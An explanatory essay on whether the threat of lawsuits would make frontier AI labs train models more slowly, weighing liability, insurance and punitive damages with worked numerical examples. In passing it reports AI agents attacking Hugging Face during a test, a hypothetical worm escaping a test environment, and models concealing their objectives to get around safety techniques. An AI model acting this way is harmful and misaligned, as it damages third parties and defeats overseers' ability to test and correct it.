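# Would the threat of ruinous liability make AI labs slow down on their own?

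## The argument that lawsuits will do the work of a pause

In most industries, companies are subject to both safety regulation and liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm they cause. Some commentators and officials argue that the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face lawsuits big enough to bankrupt them or wipe out most of their owners' stake. They think fear of such lawsuits will make the labs slow down on their own, and that governments therefore need neither a law that pauses AI development nor an agency that approves new models.

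### The exchange of September 2026

The argument became prominent through a dispute between Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and an adviser to President Trump. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He wrote that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors and that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He also pointed to an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

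Amodei proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to that at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and governments to seek some agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so he asked for a waiver (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

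David Sacks answered the next day. He chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In a post on X, which the conservative site Townhall (2026) reproduced at length, he told the two leading labs to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that they needed nobody's permission and should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law or for an approval process "that supersedes product liability". He added that they had selfish reasons to slow down: "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack." After the Hugging Face attack, he argued, trading some raw power for reliability was "simply good business".

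Sacks's wording is narrower than the general argument, because he tied liability to products and to one kind of harm. He also named a second pressure, from customers who avoid unpredictable models, so a lab that slows down after an incident may be responding to its customers and hardly at all to the threat of lawsuits. Trading power for reliability is also largely a choice about the product, and a lab could make that choice while still training its next model as fast as before.

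Sacks's reliance on lawsuits is also in tension with his remark to CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". The threat of lawsuits can be no larger than the harm that people might sue over, so if the danger is slight, the labs have little to fear from the courts and little reason to slow. A defender of Sacks could accept this and call it the argument's best feature. Sacks conceded that he cannot see what the labs see, and under liability he would not need to. Liability gives a lab reason to hold back only if the lab privately judges its next model dangerous, and no official needs to know which labs have judged correctly. A blanket pause lacks that flexibility. Liability keeps this advantage only as long as the lab itself pays for being wrong.

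### Who took up liability, and for what purpose

The plainest case for liability in place of regulation came two weeks later in the *Wall Street Journal*. Kessler's column *The Real AI Fear* (2026), which ran under the claim that liability is "much more effective than regulation", compared the labs to German carmakers. BMW and Mercedes won approval in Germany in 2024 for Level 3 driving, in which the driver may look away from the road until the car asks for help. This year both paused the rollout and fell back on Level 2, in which the driver must keep watching. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was the courts, which would probably blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the manufacturer for a Level 3 crash.

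Most of the others who called for liability that month did not want it as a substitute for anything. Josh Marshall replied to Sacks on 14 September in *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, on the news site Talking Points Memo. Though no ally of Sacks, he thought liability was a key issue because he sees the past quarter century of Big Tech as a story of externalities, costs that a company's activity imposes on other people and that the company never pays. He was concerned with who bears those costs, which is a separate question from whether the labs would slow down if they had to pay them.

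On 17 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, objected to rewarding AI executives with an antitrust exemption and proposed instead to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". He had suggested a stronger version, a simple threat of ruinous lawsuits, three years earlier at a Senate hearing in May 2023. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the transcript. Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would help, because he thought industries usually capture the agencies that supervise them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and he wondered how IBM would like a lawsuit for a hundred billion dollars. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley had come to support liability and regulation together.

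The *New York Times* editorial board took a similar line in a piece that the Indian daily DT Next reprinted. Liability is "an incomplete answer", the board wrote, but the laws already exist and they are powerful. The board would prefer a federal commission that licenses new models, but it doesn't expect one soon and regards lawsuits as the best option in the meantime. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* makes a related argument from the left. It likewise starts from distrust of the people who would run an agency, and it adds criminal liability for executives.

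Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed that labs should pay but did not think it followed that regulation is unnecessary. He argued that aviation has both regulation and liability, and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, extended the point to cars, drugs and finance, where the law combines government standards, checks on compliance, investigation of accidents and lawsuits. When Marcus answered Hawley as a witness in 2023, he also warned that litigation can take a decade or more and that old laws leave gaps. His comparison with aviation shows that regulation and liability can coexist, but it does not show how much restraint either would produce alone, and Sacks and Kessler's argument depends on that.

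Legal scholars also disagree about whether to rely on liability. The Institute for Law & AI defended it as the most suitable policy tool for many of AI's risks, in a reply to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas. Frazier thinks it is premature to rely on the courts while norms for AI are still forming, and he doubts that judges have the technical knowledge to apply the law consistently.

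Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation, including powers for the authorities to block the training or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. He would also keep existing civil liability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so a company that had obeyed every AI rule would still pay for harm caused by its negligence. Congress may soon consider whether to add regulation to liability. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

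### What the legal terms mean

The participants use "liability" for several different rules, and what a lab has reason to fear depends on which rule applies. In general, the word means a legal duty to answer for harm. For example, a driver who backs into a parked car owes its owner the cost of the repair.

Under negligence law, people are liable only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper leaves spilled oil on the floor all afternoon and a customer slips on it, she is negligent. If she had put out a warning sign and mopped up promptly, she would probably owe nothing for the fall. *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, an article in the online magazine The Argument, describes the standard as the caution an ordinary person in the defendant's position would exercise. The injured person must also show that the defendant owed them a duty of care.

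Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm must pay for it, even if they were careful. The usual example is a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbour, however strong the cage. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds the example of blasting with dynamite and proposes that courts treat the creation of poorly understood AI systems the same way. The rule applies only to a fairly short list of dangerous activities, and the *Times* editorial board gives toxic chemical storage and nuclear power as examples.

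Product liability, the term that Sacks used, holds manufacturers and sellers responsible when their defective products hurt people. If a new car's steering fails and the car hits a wall, the injured driver can claim against the manufacturer. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software companies have long been protected from such claims, with a few exceptions, including a case against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast its users were travelling. In the European Union, however, rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, as Constantin notes.

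Punitive damages come on top of compensation. Suppose a landlord hides an inspector's report that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and a tenant falls ill. The landlord owes her for her medical bills and lost wages. A jury may add a sum to punish him and deter other landlords, so the total can exceed the harm he did.

Limited liability protects a company's shareholders by capping their losses at the amount they invested, as Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains. Someone who puts $1,000 into a restaurant chain that then poisons hundreds of customers may lose the $1,000, but the victims cannot claim her house.

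### Three kinds of slowdown

"Slowing down" is just as loose a phrase. It can mean limiting what a product does or who may use it, delaying the release of a finished model, or training more capable models more slowly. Amodei asked for slower training, and a pause law would compel it. Anyone who proposes liability as a replacement for such a law therefore has to show that the fear of lawsuits makes labs train more slowly.

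Much of the evidence offered is about liability changing products, not slowing AI development. Kessler's carmakers withdrew a feature from their cars, but that doesn't show how fast they went on developing self-driving technology. The *Times* board cites cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids, where lawsuits led manufacturers to make products safer or restrict access to them. The Argument predicts that liable AI companies would work hard to stop their models from helping with crimes or promoting scams. It says they might also stop them from giving medical advice, which would be worse for users whom a chatbot would have told to go to the emergency room. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was also talking about release when he said, "If the product is not safe, just don't release it." The blogger decadeseven, in *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, builds a case for liability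 around that remark and expects liability to produce better testing and quicker repairs.

With most products, delaying a release would also slow the next generation, because the maker learns from customers and needs their money. This is partly true of AI, but a lab can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so the model may speed up development before any customer has access to it. Anthropic treats release and training separately. Mynavi News reports that the company is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that sets a new standard of capability, during which it will not use that model for research into making the next one more capable. It has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027. This postponement directly delays training, and the reasons Anthropic gave were security and alignment, the work of making a model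 behave as its developers intend.

### The conditions the argument needs

The risk of being sued for a ruinous sum would make a lab train more slowly only if four conditions were met. Each may be met in part, but meeting one fully does not make up for another that is not met at all.

The threat must be large and likely enough to matter. Economists measure it as expected liability, which is the damages a company would actually pay multiplied by the chance of having to pay them. If a lab could pay $300 billion in full, a figure within the range of Amodei's botnet, and saw a 1 percent chance of having to, its expected liability would be $3 billion. At a 0.01 percent chance it would be $30 million, which a company with tens of billions in revenue would barely notice. The chance depends on everything that could go wrong for the people suing, such as failing to prove which system did the damage.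 Marcus's decade of litigation would also delay any payment.

To slow labs down, the threat of liability must also depend on how fast they move. A lab that fears a negligence claim can respond with more testing and tighter security and carry on at the same speed. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a court in a negligence case is unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy the system at all. If so, even an enormous negligence threat could make labs much more careful without slowing them down.

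The threat of liability must also influence the executives, directors and investors who set the pace of training, and they may not be ruined even if the company is. They face other pressures more regularly than the threat of a lawsuit that may never come. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, and *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes those commitments as a powerful incentive against any pause.

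Finally, the argument requires that a lab can slow down without losing too much to its rivals. Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, compares the industry to a Manhattan Project handed to private companies with a trillion-dollar prize for whoever finishes first, which makes speed the overriding priority. A lab that slows alone reduces its own legal risk but may lose the prize. Amodei therefore wants labs to coordinate, so that they can take time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow down without help. Labs can also be sued for coordinating. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI.

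## Why a threat larger than the company loses force

A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay $5 trillion in damages. If a court orders it to, the owners lose the company, but limited liability protects everything else they have. They would lose just as much if the damages were $1 trillion or $50 trillion. So once a lawsuit is large enough to ruin a company, the threat of a larger one gives the owners no further reason to be careful. This is a serious problem for the argument that liability would make AI labs slow down, because the worst disasters people fear from AI would cost far more than any lab is worth.

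### The judgment-proof problem

People are judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court awards against them. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that under strict liability such people take too little care, because they treat any harm larger than their assets as if it only equalled their assets. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

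A lab that is deciding whether to train its models more slowly can weigh what it would save in expected liability against what slowing would cost. If L is the harm and V is the value of the company, the lab slows only if:

(reduction in the chance of harm) × (chance of having to pay) × (the smaller of L and V) > cost of slowing

Suppose that a lab is worth $1 trillion and that its models could cause a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. At full speed, the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year. Slower training would cut that to 1 percent and cost the lab $30 billion a year. The slowdown would save society an expected $50 billion a year, which is 1 percent of $5 trillion, so it is worth the $30 billion.

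The lab's calculation is different because it can lose only $1 trillion. If it would certainly have to pay, slowing down saves it 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the chance of having to pay is only 30 percent, slowing down saves it $3 billion. Both figures are well below $30 billion, so the lab doesn't slow down.

Even if payment were certain, only a lab worth more than $3 trillion would choose to slow down. If the chance of payment were 30 percent, no lab would slow down, however rich, because 30 percent of society's $50 billion is only $15 billion. Limited assets and the chance of escaping payment are therefore separate problems, and a reform that solves only one may not be enough.

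Liability works much better when the harm is less than the company is worth. Suppose the disaster would do $300 billion of damage, as Amodei's botnet might. Cutting the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth $3 billion to society, and the same to the lab if it would certainly have to pay, so the lab would accept a slowdown that cost $2 billion. With a 30 percent chance of having to pay, the lab would save only $0.9 billion and would refuse, but courts could correct for that by awarding a little over three times the damages. That award would be $1 trillion, the lab's entire value. If the harm were any larger, the lab could not pay the multiplied damages in full, and the correction would fall short.

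The limit also affects which precautions a lab chooses. A lab might have enough money to make either a $1 trillion accident or a $5 trillion accident one percentage point less likely, but not both. Society would gain five times as much from reducing the risk of the larger one, but the lab saves the same amount either way and may as well do whichever is easier.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a defendant who takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts counted slower training as part of reasonable care, the lab in the example would escape the whole 2 percent risk of a lawsuit by slowing down, saving $20 billion instead of $10 billion. That is still less than the cost of slowing down, but a lab worth more than $1.5 trillion would save enough to do it. This depends on courts being willing to judge how fast a lab trains its models.

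### How the prospect of ruin changes the sum

The formula leaves out some effects of being close to ruin, one of which makes precautions cheaper for the company's owners. Randolph Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that victims cannot collect money already spent on precautions if the disaster happens anyway. If the company goes bankrupt, its owners would have lost that money in any case, so the precautions have cost them nothing. In principle, this discount can lead a company with limited assets to take more care than society would want. In the example, the lab still faces a 1 percent chance of ruin after it slows down, so the discount is only 1 percent of $30 billion, or $0.3 billion. It would be large only for a lab that thought its own ruin quite likely.

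A company that is nearly insolvent also has a reason to gamble. Suppose it has $100 billion in assets and $90 billion in debts, so its owners' stake is worth $10 billion. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $40 billion or losing $60 billion. On average the bet loses $10 billion. But if it succeeds, the owners' stake rises to $50 billion, and if it fails, they lose only their $10 billion and the lenders bear the rest. The bet raises the average value of the owners' stake from $10 billion to $25 billion. Lawsuits can put a company in the same position. If a lab already expects to lose a ruinous case over one accident, the threat of a second lawsuit can hardly restrain it, and a risky new model may be its best chance of survival.

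Finally, liability adds no deterrent if the disaster would destroy the company anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Such a disaster would leave no courts or plaintiffs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi made a similar point about investors, writing that Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically if AI kills everyone.

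Smaller disasters can have some of the same effect. Suppose an accident would drive away so many customers that a $1 trillion lab lost $600 billion of its value before anyone sued. The lab already has a reason to avoid that loss, and lawsuits can threaten only the remaining $400 billion. In the example, $6 billion of the $10 billion that the lab saves by slowing would then come from keeping its customers, and $4 billion from avoiding liability. Adding the fear of losing customers to the fear of losing the whole company in court counts some of the same money twice.

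### Anthropic's value and its commitments

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its disclosures let us compare the example with a real lab. In its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, has the capacity to cover. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. Still, Anthropic has acknowledged that the harm could be too large for the usual sources of compensation.

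Anthropic's market value is close to the $1 trillion in the example. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares that employees and others have the right to acquire (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). At any of these values, a lab with the risks in the example would save at most $20 billion by slowing down, so it would not slow down if doing so cost $30 billion.

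Anthropic has also promised to spend enormous sums on computing. Press reports give totals that differ by almost $400 billion, mainly because they count different things. The lower total, about $518 billion, covers six partners over a decade. It comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) lists its parts. The higher total covers the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, and some run until 2045. The first public version of the prospectus left this total blank, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic filled in $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

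The table compares the draft with the November version, in billions of dollars. The contract figures for November come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

| Supplier | September draft | November prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 121.3 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 47.2 |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 |
| AMD | over 20 | not counted |
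| Nscale and Lambda | not counted | up to 85.9 |
| Other contracts | not counted | about 255 |
| Total | about 518 | 900.9 |

The $255 billion for other contracts is the remainder after subtracting the named ones, and it would be larger if Anthropic counted less than the maximum for SpaceXAI. Larger contracts with the original partners explain only about $62 billion of the difference between the totals. Most of the rest comes from contracts missing from the draft total. The November total leaves out AMD because that deal has no fixed price. Such deals could add another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

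Anthropic does not have to pay either total soon. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could also avoid some of the payments. It cannot avoid roughly 80 percent of the draft total, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but it could cancel most of the SpaceXAI deal at 90 days' notice.

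Anthropic is far from insolvent, but the commitments could bring it closer if its growth stalled. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at that level, the owners would have the same reason to gamble as the owners of the indebted company. But the commitments do not by themselves make slower training expensive. Anthropic has more customer demand than it has computing capacity to serve, so it could earn money from at least some of the capacity it took away from training.

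### Why victims could collect less than the market value

A company's market value is what investors will pay for its future profits, and victims cannot collect profits that the company never makes. Anthropic's future profits depend on customers trusting its models, staff not leaving for competitors, and governments allowing it to operate. A disaster large enough to produce trillion-dollar claims would threaten all three at once. Even without a disaster, Anthropic's shares lost about a quarter of their opening price within a week and closed at $82.79 on 25 November.

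The money victims could reach most easily is much less than $1 trillion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. It expected to raise about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners. Before fees and further spending, that comes to about $237 billion, or roughly a fifth of the company's value at the offer price. Anthropic also has a $14.8 billion credit facility, but borrowing doesn't make a company worth more, and banks would be reluctant to lend to one that had just caused a disaster.

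Victims could not simply seize the chips either, because Anthropic leases many of them. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic failed, that company would still own the equipment.

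In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, and accident victims generally share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors in proportion to what each is owed. Anthropic's suppliers could claim for broken contracts, though they would have to subtract what they earned by renting the capacity to someone else. If they claimed even half of the $900.9 billion, the victims of a $500 billion disaster would share the remaining assets almost equally with them.

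A bankruptcy court could also keep the company running and give the victims its shares, so they might collect more than the cash. But the shares would be worth only what the business was worth after the disaster. The most the owners can lose from the disaster as a whole is still the company's full market value before it happened. Lawsuits can take only the part of that value that survives the disaster itself, which may be small for a lab whose business depends on trust.

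### Compulsory insurance

One way to make a lab face a loss larger than its own value is to require it to insure against the harm it might do. The lab would then pay every year for a remote loss that it could otherwise mostly ignore. An insurer that covered the whole $5 trillion in the example would charge at least $100 billion a year while the chance of disaster was 2 percent. If the lab slowed down and the chance fell to 1 percent, the premium would fall to $50 billion. The lab would save $50 billion by spending $30 billion, so it would slow down.

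Insurers are not offering anything like this now. Anthropic told investors that the market for AI insurance is new and that the company may be unable to insure some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers are adding broad exclusions for AI-related losses to ordinary business policies while they begin to sell separate AI cover. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, cyber insurance developed the same way. Older policies covered losses from cyberattacks without mentioning them, insurers then excluded those losses, and a separate market grew up.

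When an insurance policy excludes a harm, the lab must pay for it out of its own money, which strengthens the threat of liability if the lab can afford the damages. If the damages exceed what the lab can pay, the exclusion removes one of the few sources of money from which victims could recover the rest.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. If an insurer covered the whole $5 trillion but charged the same premium at any speed, the lab would save nothing by slowing down, whereas without insurance it saved $10 billion.

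In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard when two conditions hold. First, there must be a problem for the insurer to correct, such as a company that cannot pay for the harm it may cause, a race for market share or overconfident managers. Second, the insurer must be willing and able to correct it. The insurer can set each company's premium according to its risk, leave it to pay part of every loss, inspect its work, or refuse to cover it until it improves. Whether an insurer does these things depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not pay for the research.

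Trout thinks insurance is most useful against catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers who are harmed can punish the company by leaving. He finds much in frontier AI for insurers to correct, but doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurer on its own. He proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, and a single specialised insurer for the few leading labs. Ideally the labs would own it together, which would give each a stake in preventing its rivals' disasters. He would not let a lab meet the requirement with its own insurer, because it would be paying premiums to itself.

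The proposal's weakest point is the amount of money it needs. In the example, every $100 billion of cover adds only $1 billion to what the lab saves by slowing. The lab would need more than $2 trillion of cover, on top of its own $1 trillion, before slowing was worth $30 billion to it, and Anthropic has warned that the whole industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. The premiums would also be hard to afford, since a premium of $100 billion a year is about three times the $33.2 billion of revenue Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026. A supporter could answer that a lab that can't afford to insure its risks shouldn't be taking them. That may be right, but a requirement that closes a lab is much stronger than the voluntary slowdown Sacks had in mind.

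The price would also have to be roughly right, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. Trout discusses evidence from critics of regulation by insurance, who have found insurers charging too little to win business, and some encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. An advantage of Trout's design is that a single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. But it would still have to decide how much more dangerous faster training is, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

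Even a modest amount of cover might do some good, because an insurer with $100 billion at stake would want to inspect the lab. It could make cover conditional on better security or testing, and could in principle limit how much computing power the lab used for training. But if the law forbids a lab to operate without insurance, an insurer can stop its work by refusing cover, much as a licensing agency could by refusing a licence. Compulsory insurance therefore needs a new law and gives insurers the power of approval, so people who favour liability as a way to avoid both cannot easily rely on such insurance. Lawmakers could instead require labs to post a bond, money set aside in advance to pay for harm, but a lab cannot set aside more than it can raise.

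### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make labs pay before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and did $10 million of damage, and the same behaviour could have shut down hospitals across the country. The lab would pay the $10 million, plus an amount for the much larger harm that it risked and could never have paid for. Weil would make the extra amount largest for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also do most to prevent a catastrophe.

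In the running example, the lab could pay for only $1 trillion of a $5 trillion disaster. With a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the other $4 trillion amounts to $80 billion a year in expected harm that the lab would never pay for. Suppose the lab also has a 20 percent chance each year of a near miss, which slower training would reduce to 10 percent. If courts awarded $400 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the lab would expect to pay the missing $80 billion a year. Slowing down would save it $40 billion a year in punitive damages, plus the $10 billion it saved before. The total equals the $50 billion gain to society, so the lab would slow down.

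The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were also 2 percent a year, the award would have to be $4 trillion, which the lab could not pay either. With these numbers, near misses must be at least four times as common as catastrophes for the award not to exceed the company's value. The scheme also fails if the catastrophe is the first sign of danger, because there is no earlier accident for which a court could award damages.

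American law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. An award of $400 billion for $10 million of damage would be 40,000 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes taken account of the harm a defendant's behaviour might have caused, which Weil's supporters could cite, but never on anything like this scale. A court would also first have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If the judge put that chance at 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the right award would fall from $400 billion to $40 billion.

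A lab might also respond by suppressing the warning signs without reducing the danger. Suppose it settled quietly with victims, logged less of what its models do and told outsiders less, and this halved the chance that a near miss reached a court. That would save it $40 billion in punitive damages, as much as slowing down would. If the secrecy cost $1 billion, the lab would choose it over a $30 billion slowdown, and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 2 percent. The public would also lose the information near misses provide about which systems are dangerous.

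A lab could do something similar without meaning to hide anything. It might train its model until the embarrassing small accidents stopped, and find out too late that the model still behaved dangerously in situations the training had not covered. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. A heavy penalty for visible misbehaviour could make that problem worse if it led labs to train away the misbehaviour without fixing its cause.

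Legislators could reduce the temptation to hide accidents by requiring labs to report near misses, lowering damages for labs that report promptly, and rewarding employees who expose cover-ups. Somebody would then have to inspect the labs for unreported accidents.

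## Which legal rules press on pace and which only on care

Even a lab that could pay for all the harm it caused might not slow down. Under some legal rules, a company can avoid liability by being careful, no matter how much of an activity it does, so a careful lab could train models as fast as it likes.

### Care and activity level

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated two things that determine how many accidents people cause. Their level of care is how cautiously they do something, such as how attentively they drive. Their activity level is how much of it they do, such as how many miles they drive.

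Under negligence, drivers who take reasonable care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen. They have no legal reason to consider those accidents when deciding how far to drive, so they may go out on a whim. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause. Each extra mile adds to their expected bill, so they drive less. Similarly, strictly liable taxi firms raise their fares to cover the cost of accidents, and customers take fewer rides.

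A lab faces the same choice when it decides how many generations of models to train in a year. Suppose each generation has a 3 percent chance of causing a $300 billion accident, and reasonable precautions costing $1 billion would cut that to 1 percent. The lab would take the precautions under either rule, because without them it would expect to pay $9 billion in damages for each generation. With them, it would still expect to pay $3 billion per generation under strict liability, but nothing under negligence.

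The table shows what each generation is worth in billions of dollars, after the lab has paid for the precautions. A fifth generation would lose money.

| Generation | Added profit | Remaining expected harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Under negligence, the lab trains all four generations, because each adds to its profit and the remaining harm falls on other people. Under strict liability, it stops after two. This halves its pace without any official telling it to slow down, which is the result Sacks and Kessler need.

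However, a lab can respond to strict liability by making its models safer instead of training fewer. If the lab could spend another $0.3 billion to halve the remaining risk of its third generation, its expected damages would fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, and the third generation would be worth training. Liability would not have slowed the lab down, though the outcome would still be good if the added safety were real.

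The difference between the rules matters most when the victims are strangers, such as the targets of a cyberattack, because they cannot punish the lab by taking their business elsewhere.

Strict liability can also make victims less cautious. A hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to limit how much of its equipment it connects to an AI agent. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the harm done and each side's care can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity.

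### Whether a negligence case can reach pace

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases.

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan disagrees. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can itself be a failure to take care. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, one judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a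 substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts tolerate needless car trips because society does, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar custom excusing the release of a dangerous AI system. He also found no case in which a developer had defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour; developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

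Ramakrishnan is persuasive about release, but the argument applies less well to the number of models a lab trains in a year. A jury normally hears about one accident and judges the decisions that led to it. It could find that the lab should never have released the model involved, but it would have much more trouble finding that the lab should have trained two models that year instead of four, since the other three had hurt nobody.

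Speed can still count against a lab that saves time by skipping precautions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, claims OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If juries accept claims like this, labs will have a strong reason to finish testing a model before they release it, though they can train the next one in the meantime.

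### When a lab becomes liable

Nobody can sue a lab for damages until its model has done harm, and many kinds of harm, such as scams that use the model, can happen only after the model reaches the public. A lab can therefore reduce its liability without slowing its research by releasing fewer models. If all the risk in the example came from release, a strictly liable lab could train four generations, release two and use the others to help build their successors. It would give up some sales but owe no damages for the models it held back.

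That strategy is less attractive if models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. In 2024, two years before that attack, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described a similar hypothetical accident in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Researchers assessing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The three writers thought existing law could make the company pay if it had failed to take reasonable precautions.

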